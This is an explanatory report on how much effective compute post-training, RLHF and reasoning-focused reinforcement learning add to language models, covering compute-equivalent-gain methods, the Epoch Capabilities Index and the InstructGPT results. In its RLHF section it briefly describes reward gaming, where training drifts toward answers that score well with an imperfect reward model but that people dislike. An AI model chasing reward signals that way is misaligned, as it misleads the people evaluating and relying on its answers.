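# How much effective compute post-training and reinforcement learning for reasoning have added to language models

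## Training stages, effective compute and algorithmic progress

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the network learns to predict the text in a very large corpus. Post-training is all later training of the same network, which uses examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers and, since 2024, problems whose answers a computer can check. Post-training turned text predictors into chatbots, and then into systems that work through hard mathematics step by step.

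Researchers often measure the gains from post-training by how much more compute pretraining would have needed to reach the same results without it. Most published estimates of how fast AI methods improve each year are based on pretraining alone. Post-training gains could be included in those estimates or counted separately, and the choice affects whether progress seems to have sped up since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

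### From raw text to an answer

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. At each token, the network assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

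Developers count the cost of this in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. For the imaginary model, the total is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the work on long texts, and for "mixture-of-experts" models, which run only part of the network on each token, only the active parameters count.

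The next stage is instruction tuning, which is supervised training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. It teaches the model to answer questions. Each token takes the same compute as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller. Training on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the pretraining compute.

People find it easier to judge answers than to write them, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead of example answers. People choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This changes the model's tone, helpfulness and willingness to refuse. RLHF uses compute to generate the answers, score them and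 update the language model.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the model's work. The model attempts each mathematics problem or programming task many times, the program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers call them reasoning models. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts and training on them. Consider a hypothetical run with 100,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it about 6, so the run takes roughly 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a seven-hundredth of pretraining. A developer can increase the compute as far as the budget allows by adding problems,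 making more attempts at each or allowing longer ones.

Inference compute is the compute used to run the model after training, when its parameters no longer change. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for this model. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, while a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens to reach its answer takes forty times as much. Unlike training compute, which is used once, inference compute is needed for every question. Part of a reasoning model's advantage comes from this inference compute, which the training figure does not include.

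These stages are less distinct than the outline suggests. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 OpenAI essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's abilities and everything later as "elicitation", which draws out abilities already latent in the network. Pachocki calls this picture simplified and acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the distinction between training phases. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities or also adds new ones.

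### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

More compute makes a better model, but so do better methods. To put both on one scale, researchers convert methods into compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, sets out the idea with a graph. Draw a line that relates training compute to capability for one way of building models. Now introduce an improvement, such as better filtering of the training data. The line moves to the left, because the same capability takes less compute. The factor by which it moves is the efficiency gain, and

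effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If a developer doubles its training compute and triples the efficiency of its methods, its effective compute grows sixfold. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on six times the compute. When the efficiency gain comes from a single technique, researchers call it the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

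Algorithmic progress is the same idea spread over time: the yearly factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If a result took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ this year, algorithmic progress ran at 4× a year. Some researchers prefer the name software progress, because the factor includes better data as well as better algorithms, and the Epoch AI essay argues that data may account for the bulk of it. One of its examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute that had gone into the original. (Somebody had to train the teacher first, and the 3% leaves that out.)

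A single efficiency factor makes sense only if a technique saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A figure measured on small models therefore can't be assumed to hold for frontier models.

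The definition of effective compute can also be applied to post-training. If a round of post-training adds 1% to total compute and improves the model as much as a fivefold larger pretraining run would have, the formula gives an efficiency gain of almost five. In practice, as Epoch AI notes, developers have published too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

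### Prediction loss and benchmark scores

All of this presupposes some measure of capability, and researchers use two, which can disagree.

Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Loss is also called log-perplexity, since perplexity is its exponential. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models, measured on the company's own code. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is customary, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%.

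A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Benchmarks come closer than loss to measuring what users want, but each is informative only over a limited range of ability. Improvement doesn't show in the score when a model already answers nearly every question or is still far from answering any. A better-pretrained model can therefore have a lower loss than its predecessor but the same benchmark score.

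Capability gains that don't lower perplexity matter more here. Pachocki lists as a weakness of perplexity that chain-of-thought reasoning "does not reduce perplexity", although it drastically increases capabilities. Loss on a body of text measures how well a model predicts that text, including its mistakes and digressions. Post-training rewards a model for answering well, and a model can become far better at solving equations without getting better at predicting the next line of someone else's code. RLHF can even raise the loss on ordinary text, because it makes the model write less like the average author.

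Measuring progress by loss therefore misses most of what post-training does. In the best-known study of this kind, Epoch AI researchers compared 231 language models by log-perplexity in 2024 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. They state that this figure covers pretraining only and omits "post-training enhancements", which include further training, prompting, tools, scaffolding (software that runs a model through a task in several steps) and selecting the best of several answers. Benchmark scores of finished models reflect all of these, but they also reflect a developer's efforts to do well on the particular benchmark, which may help with little else.

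### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks saturate within a few years, sometimes within months, so tracking progress over a longer period requires combining them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and the index includes 41 benchmarks according to a 2026 Epoch AI *Overview*. Models tested on several benchmarks link them to one another. If the same models do well on benchmark A and badly on benchmark B, then B is harder, and a later model tested only on B can still be placed on the common scale.

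Each model gets one number, its capability C, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Raising a model's capability from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore raise its score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

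Epoch AI estimates all the numbers together from the table of scores. It first used a least-squares fit, then switched to a Bayesian model with better-justified margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The equation does not determine where zero lies or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150 by convention. Only comparisons between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

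The fit does not use training compute or release date. Researchers can therefore use the index to study how capability depends on compute without assuming the answer, but the index does not define how many FLOP an ECI point corresponds to. The fit also simplifies by giving each model a single level of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images.

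For OpenAI, the fall in pretraining loss can be compared with the rise in ECI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the company's published losses and found a fall of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, the loss would have fallen by about 0.06 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data, more than the distance between the two anchor models. These figures don't justify crediting post-training with the whole difference between the small fall in loss and the large rise in ECI, because nobody knows how low the loss can go, and OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models near that floor. Pretraining has also sped up, with the loss falling about seven times faster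 from February 2026 than before.

### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

In early 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its 2020 base model GPT-3 trained further with instruction tuning and RLHF. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, built on GPT-3.5 with much the same method, and for nearly two years afterwards frontier developers mostly refined that method in post-training.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 in December. The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 with its parameters and an account of its training, which let outsiders study a method that OpenAI had only outlined. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the last model on Epoch AI's non-reasoning frontier. For simplicity, Epoch AI classes every later model as a reasoning model.

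By 2026 reasoning models were standard at the frontier. Every model that set a new overall record on the ECI between September 2024 and the summer of 2026 was a reasoning model. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a new high of 174.

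## How a compute-equivalent gain is calculated

Ten extra points on one benchmark may be easy to get and ten on another very hard, so raw scores can't show which of two techniques did more for a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by asking how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. The calculation has four steps:

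1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would reach p*.
4. Divide to get CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose a model trained on 10²³ FLOP scores 40%, a technique raises its score to 55%, and models without the technique reach 55% at 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The technique's CEG is then 5. A technique that doesn't change the score has a CEG of 1, and one that lowers it has a CEG below 1.

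The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, dividing compute between parameters and training tokens in the way that gives the best performance. It also assumes that the extra compute in step 3 goes into more pretraining of the same general kind, not into practice for the test. The formula leaves out the compute that the technique itself uses. Davidson and colleagues recorded this separately, listing the one-time compute for fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) and any increase in inference compute. A technique that multiplies the compute per answer by a hundred can therefore have the same CEG as one that adds none.

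Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary measurements. Most of the uncertainty comes from step 3, which concerns a model that usually nobody has trained.

### Finding the matching compute

The most cautious method needs only two existing models, a small one with the technique and a larger one without it. If the small one scores higher, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the CEG. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, gives a worked case. Its developers added six improvements to the way they fine-tuned the model and chose which programs to submit. With all six, a model with 284 million parameters, trained on 354 billion tokens, solved 7.5% of the problems. Without them, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 590 billion tokens, solved 6.7%. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model had used

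(1.1 × 10⁹ × 590 × 10⁹) / (284 × 10⁶ × 354 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5

times as much compute and still did worse. Matching the small model would have taken more than that, and Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 6.

This kind of bound depends on which models exist. If the largest plain model used 20 times the compute of the small improved one, the comparison can't show a gain above 20, however good the technique is.

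To get an estimate instead of a bound, one can assume that a score rises by the same number of points each time compute grows by the same factor. The relation is then a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Davidson and colleagues used this assumption for an OpenAI experiment on verifiers, which are models that rate candidate solutions so that the system can submit the best one. OpenAI's researchers had compared two ways of training a verifier for mathematics. In outcome supervision, the verifier learns from whether the final answer was right. In process supervision, it learns from people's judgments of each reasoning step. Process supervision scored about 8 points higher. With outcome supervision, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 72% against the smaller model's 52%, a difference of 20 points. On the straight-line assumption, 8 points correspond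 to 8/20 of that distance on the logarithmic scale:

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

More generally, if a tenfold increase in compute adds b points, an improvement of Δ points has a CEG of 10^(Δ/b). Because the slope b is in the exponent, a modest error in b produces a large error in the CEG. For example, the survey also estimates the CEG of LATS, a program that has a language model search through possible courses of action. LATS beat ReAct, an earlier agent method, by 39 points on a question-answering benchmark. Davidson and colleagues based the slope only on the 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, guessing that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute. That gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the difference between the two models had been 20 points, the CEG would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate of 400 very uncertain because it rests on two data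 points.

A straight line also runs past 100% sooner or later, which a benchmark score can't do. The usual remedy is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, with training compute in place of the capability score. It is easiest to handle through the odds of a correct answer, which are the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, then rises in a straight line:

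log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(training compute),

and inverting the curve gives

CEG = 10^(rise in log-odds / b).

Take a model that answers half the questions correctly. Its odds are 1 and its log-odds are 0. A technique lifts it to 80%, where the odds are 4 and the log-odds 1.386. What this is worth in compute depends on how fast plain models improve on the benchmark:

| Training compute of the plain model | Score if log-odds rise by 1.386 per tenfold compute | Score if they rise by 0.693 |
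|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 50% |
| 10× | 80% | 67% |
| 100× | 94% | 80% |

The technique has a CEG of 10 on the steeper curve and 100 on the flatter one, even though its effect is the same in both cases. If the log-odds rose by only 0.139 per tenfold increase in compute, the CEG would be ten billion. A flat baseline inflates the CEG, so a very large figure may mean only that extra pretraining does little for that particular test.

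Measurement error also matters more near the top of the curve. On a 100-question test with the steeper slope, raising the model's score from 50 to 51 correct answers adds 7% to the estimated compute, while raising it from 97 to 98 doubles the estimate.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses the sigmoid method. It fits the curve to OpenAI's GPT series and finds that matching the reasoning model o1's score would take roughly ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The method requires a family of several models with known training compute, and few families qualify. Epoch AI found too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok and had no compute estimates for Gemini. Each new model in the GPT series had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so some of the rise along the curve comes from those methods. This makes compute look more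 effective than it was and may make the CEG too low. When the CEG is very large, the matching compute is, in Epoch AI's word, "fictional", because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run of that size.

The baseline can also change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) took post-trained models from a public leaderboard of open-weight models and fitted sigmoids of their scores against the pretraining compute of their base models. It fitted successive periods separately to see how far the curve had shifted between them. Anyone who estimates a CEG from models that have already had some post-training needs to specify which period the models come from, because the same new technique will show a smaller gain over later, better-trained models.

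### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, but applied the lower-bound or the straight-line method to published results for each technique, generally from a single paper. They sorted post-training enhancements into five classes: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. The data class covers better material for fine-tuning and includes instruction tuning and RLHF.

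Only some of these change the model's parameters. Prompting techniques and the scaffolding programs in the survey leave the model as it was and increase the inference compute instead. A selection of the estimates shows the range:

| Technique | CEG | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools | above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | 1× |
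| Few-shot prompting, which adds solved examples to the prompt | above 26 on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark; lower on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | above 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80× |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | above 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
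| Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that the model wrote and a computer checked | above 22 on a programming benchmark | 0.04% | 1× |

Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5, and some had a CEG above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the pretraining compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary of the survey, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks".

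A CEG applies only to the task it was measured on. Toolformer could call a translation system, yet it showed no significant improvement at translation, so its CEG there was about 1. A technique with a CEG of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model as useful overall as twenty times the compute would, because more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything.

The resource figures count only compute, not human labor. For process supervision, fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people also had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds a step.

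### Minerva

The survey's hardest case is Minerva, a version of Google's language model PaLM trained further on scientific text. Google's researchers assembled 118 gigabytes of this text, keeping the symbols and formatting that formulas need and that ordinary web-text cleaning often removes. They fine-tuned PaLM on it using about 10% of the original training compute, an unusually large share for the survey. They also used majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits the most common answer.

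On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Minerva, a fine-tuned version of PaLM, scored higher with 8 billion parameters than the original PaLM did with 540 billion. Google had trained both sizes of PaLM on the same number of tokens, so the compute ratio is about 67, and the lower-bound method gives a CEG above 67 for the fine-tuning alone. Davidson and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to PaLM's MATH scores and estimated a CEG of 1,700. Adding majority voting raised their estimate to 1,200,000.

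These results are consistent, since 67 is a lower bound and 1,700 is above it, but they differ by a factor of 25, and the choice between them depends largely on method. The lower bound stops at 67 because Google never trained a larger PaLM, while the straight line extends far beyond any model in the data. Even for the smallest PaLM, 1.2 million times the training compute would be about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 7,000 times the compute of the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and took this as a sign that a straight line did not describe PaLM's progress well.

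The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of method. On OCWCourses, a set of university course problems, the straight line gave 67, right at the lower bound. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the science and mathematics questions of the general-knowledge test MMLU, it gave 5 on both. These figures are all for the same round of fine-tuning, and 5 and 1,700 are both correct readings of the survey's table, so no single number describes the training's effect on the model.

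### Gains that change with scale

When a technique's CEG changes with scale, even the definition becomes ambiguous.

Suppose plain models score 40% at some amount of compute and gain 10 points for each tenfold increase, while models with a certain technique score 60% at the same compute and gain 20 points for each tenfold increase. A plain model would need 100 times the compute to reach 60%. Davidson and colleagues' formula measures this factor, which is the compute that the technique adds. A model with the technique would need only one tenth of the compute to reach 40%, so the technique saves a factor of 10. Both factors are legitimate readings of "compute-equivalent gain", but they are equal only if both kinds of model gain the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute.

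Published work uses both definitions. Davidson and colleagues measure the gain by how much compute a plain model would need to match the improved one, while Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measure it by the compute that the better method saves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which covers experiments on a scaled-down GPT-2, likewise explains a CEG of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute. It also separates techniques whose gains depend on compute from those whose gains do not. It puts layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, in the compute-independent group because the technique sped up training in the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still used.

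Post-training enhancements vary in the same way. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fitted one curve to base models and another to the same models with a technique added. Chain-of-thought prompting had a much more pronounced scaling trend than self-consistency, which is majority voting over several chains of thought. Comparing the two techniques on small models could therefore mislead someone choosing between them for a large one.

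Davidson and colleagues calculated each CEG at the scale used in the original paper and did not extrapolate it to larger models. Those scales differ between techniques, so a ranking by CEG partly reflects the size of the models researchers tested each technique on.

Scale dependence also affects measured rates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models that all use the same design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer. Measured against the older LSTM network, the CEG of each successive model grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with compute. The CEG of the same models stays at 2 when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate depends on the baseline even though the amount of invention in the models is the same.

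### Weak baselines and chosen benchmarks

The formula assumes compute-optimal training, but published models often weren't trained that way. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter, while research published in 2022 recommended about 20. PaLM was therefore weaker than it could have been for its compute, which made it easier for smaller models with an added technique to beat. Minerva's "lower bound" of 67 holds only in comparison with PaLM, because a better-trained model might have matched Minerva with less compute.

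Davidson and colleagues tested how much undertraining could affect the estimate by calculating the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting a second time. They used Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they expected to be less undertrained than the PaLM models. With PaLM, the CEG had been about 9 on school mathematics and above 67 on a task that involves joining letters. With the Anthropic models, it was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the better-trained models and partly to the choice of tasks, which involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

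The eighth benchmark, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, produced a meaningless CEG of 0.05. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards. A CEG of 0.05 would normally mean that the technique did as much harm as removing 95% of the training compute, but chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

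Selection also inflates the published figures. Researchers who introduce a technique choose the benchmarks for it. A CEG can only be calculated if they also test a larger model without the technique, and they are more likely to include one when the comparison favours their method. The highest figures in the survey may therefore come from tests on which extra compute does little, and they may not carry over to other tasks. Two of the survey's 13 estimates also compare models from different families. In one, Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer with GPT-3, so differences in architecture and training data may account for some of Toolformer's apparent CEG of more than 20.

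For some tasks, C′ doesn't exist because no amount of training compute would let the bare model match the enhanced one. A language model without tools can't browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, however much text it has read. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for most scaffolding techniques, although these account for some of the largest changes in what a system can do. They suggest comparing agent programs with each other instead, which would measure improvements between agents but not the initial gain from turning a chatbot into an agent.

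They respond that many uncertain estimates "can still be informative in aggregate". Researchers could run experiments to find the most misleading cases, such as benchmarks on which compute barely helps, and then correct or drop them. They conclude that cheap enhancements can bring improvements that would otherwise take ten to a hundred times as much pretraining.

Undertrained baselines and favourable benchmarks both tend to raise the CEG, so averaging over more papers with the same faults would not remove the error. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds limited by which models were available, which biases the estimates downward. The net effect of these biases is unknown. The survey is good evidence that a small amount of further training can be worth several times the pretraining compute on the tasks the training was designed for. It is much weaker evidence for any particular multiple,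 and weaker still for a multiple that applies to ability in general.

### Techniques in combination

Finished models use many techniques at once, so the total effect of post-training depends on how their gains combine. The simplest guess is that the gains multiply, so that techniques with CEGs of 5 and 4 have a CEG of 20 together. Davidson and colleagues doubted this, since multiplying a handful of the survey's figures gives totals in the millions, and they suspected diminishing returns when several techniques are used on the same task. They had too little data to check, because few papers reported results for techniques both separately and together.

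In the AlphaCode experiments, the developers added six changes one after another to a model with about a billion parameters. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. The fourth and fifth changes account for most of the rise, and the share fell slightly after three of the others. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise, and adding the changes in a different order might have altered how much each one appeared to contribute.

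Eli and Joel followed up the survey for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI. They tried to extend it into a trend over time but found the data insufficient. They list reliance on an ill-defined "average task" as one weakness of their analysis, and they name experiments on how well enhancements combine as a priority.

The clearest controlled measurement so far concerns pretraining techniques. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version to measure how much compute each newer one saved. They then replaced four components at once. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

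They explain that the shortfall arises because developers choose the components of a network to work together, so removing one hurts performance more than introducing it helped. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who swapped the parts one at a time would overestimate how much each had contributed.

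The size of the shortfall is less certain than its existence. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted across several model sizes. When they used individual training runs instead, they got 2.7 and 5.9, which are still below the predictions. Their models were also tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and they tested no post-training techniques. The experiment shows that gains can fail to multiply even under controlled conditions, but it does not provide a correction factor for RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting.

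The nearest equivalent for post-training itself is an experiment by METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR ran the base model of GPT-4 and two released versions as agents on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. With the same simple agent program, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from about 5% to about 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. This gain was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best agent program. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the success rate by another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

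The result is consistent with diminishing returns but doesn't prove them. METR's staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and more effort might have narrowed the first gap. They also chose tasks whose difficulty suited their agents, which may have exaggerated the differences. But they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and OpenAI's own staff might have gained more from the later additions. METR reported the differences in percentage points and did not convert them into compute.

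Comparing a finished model with its own base model measures the total gain from post-training, including any interactions between techniques. Combining the gains from individual techniques is a poor way to estimate this total, because those gains may not multiply. However, the comparison requires access to both versions, which outside researchers rarely have for frontier models.

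## Gains from instruction tuning and human feedback

In 2022 OpenAI published a comparison of InstructGPT with its base model, GPT-3. The two share an architecture and a pretraining run, so the differences between them come from instruction tuning and RLHF. InstructGPT did far better than GPT-3 on some measures and worse on others.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. The researchers then trained the models on these answers for 16 passes. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting contractors' answers they had not seen, but people preferred the models' own answers when they had trained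 for longer.

Next, OpenAI collected comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, learned to give each answer a score r that fitted the rankings:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win 73% of the time.

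In the last step, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's parameters to increase

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z).

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and z is a passage of pretraining text. π gives the probabilities the model assigns during this training, and π₀ gives those of the demonstration-trained model it started from. The formula favors a model that earns a high reward, stays close to its starting point and still predicts ordinary text well.

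Training includes a penalty for drifting because the reward model only approximates people's judgment. Without the penalty, training can settle on answers that score well but that people dislike. OpenAI usually set β to about 0.02. At that value, making an answer a thousand times as probable incurs a penalty of only 0.14 reward points (0.02 times 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000), so training can still make large changes when the reward justifies them. Raters gave lower marks to models trained with β at 0 or 2.

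Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 of the same size, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

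### What the training was worth in compute

OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their parameter counts. Human raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on human preference was above 175/1.3, or about 130.

Davidson and colleagues give a much higher figure, above 3,900. They found that training on demonstrations helped more than making a prompted GPT-3 30 times larger, and that reinforcement learning then helped more than making the demonstration-trained model 130 times larger. The figure is the product of these two factors, but no two models in the experiment differ in size by that much. For the product to hold, the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations would have to beat a prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, which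 OpenAI never trained. The measured bound is 130, and the remaining factor of 30 is an extrapolation.

Davidson and colleagues also call the preference metric "overly optimistic", because reinforcement learning had trained InstructGPT to do well on that metric. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They found that contractors who had produced no training data ranked the models in much the same way, as did raters who saw prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the preferences of the 40 contractors who produced its training data. But it was still trained to please raters on customers' requests, while extra pretraining trains a model to predict web text, so a comparison by preference favours RLHF.

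On standard language benchmarks the picture is mixed. Davidson and colleagues found a CEG above 130 on three of them and little or no gain on the others. The scores that Ouyang and colleagues published show where the 130 comes from:

| Benchmark (no solved examples in the prompt unless stated) | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers; six sample questions with answers in the prompt) | 19.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
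| CNN/DM and TLDR (summarisation) | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 52.0 | 64.3 | 45.5 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 30.7 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 34.3 |

Plain GPT-3 barely improved with 130 times the compute on the benchmarks in the first two rows, so almost any improvement would beat that baseline. The small InstructGPT beat it by only two or three points. The TruthfulQA scores also come from an automatic grader, and human graders rated the small InstructGPT slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size. The summarisation evidence may be even weaker, because each of the twelve models has the same published scores on CNN/DM as on TLDR, which looks like a copying mistake.

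On DROP, the same arithmetic would give a CEG of less than 1/130, because the largest InstructGPT model scored below the smallest GPT-3 model.

The compute used for this training is also a little uncertain, but both estimates are under 2% of pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues put it at about 0.31% by counting the tokens that the model trained on. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for the final model against 3,640 for GPT-3, or about 1.6%. The lower estimate leaves out generating the answers, scoring them and training on the pretraining text that was mixed in, which probably explains much of the difference.

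### Usability and ability

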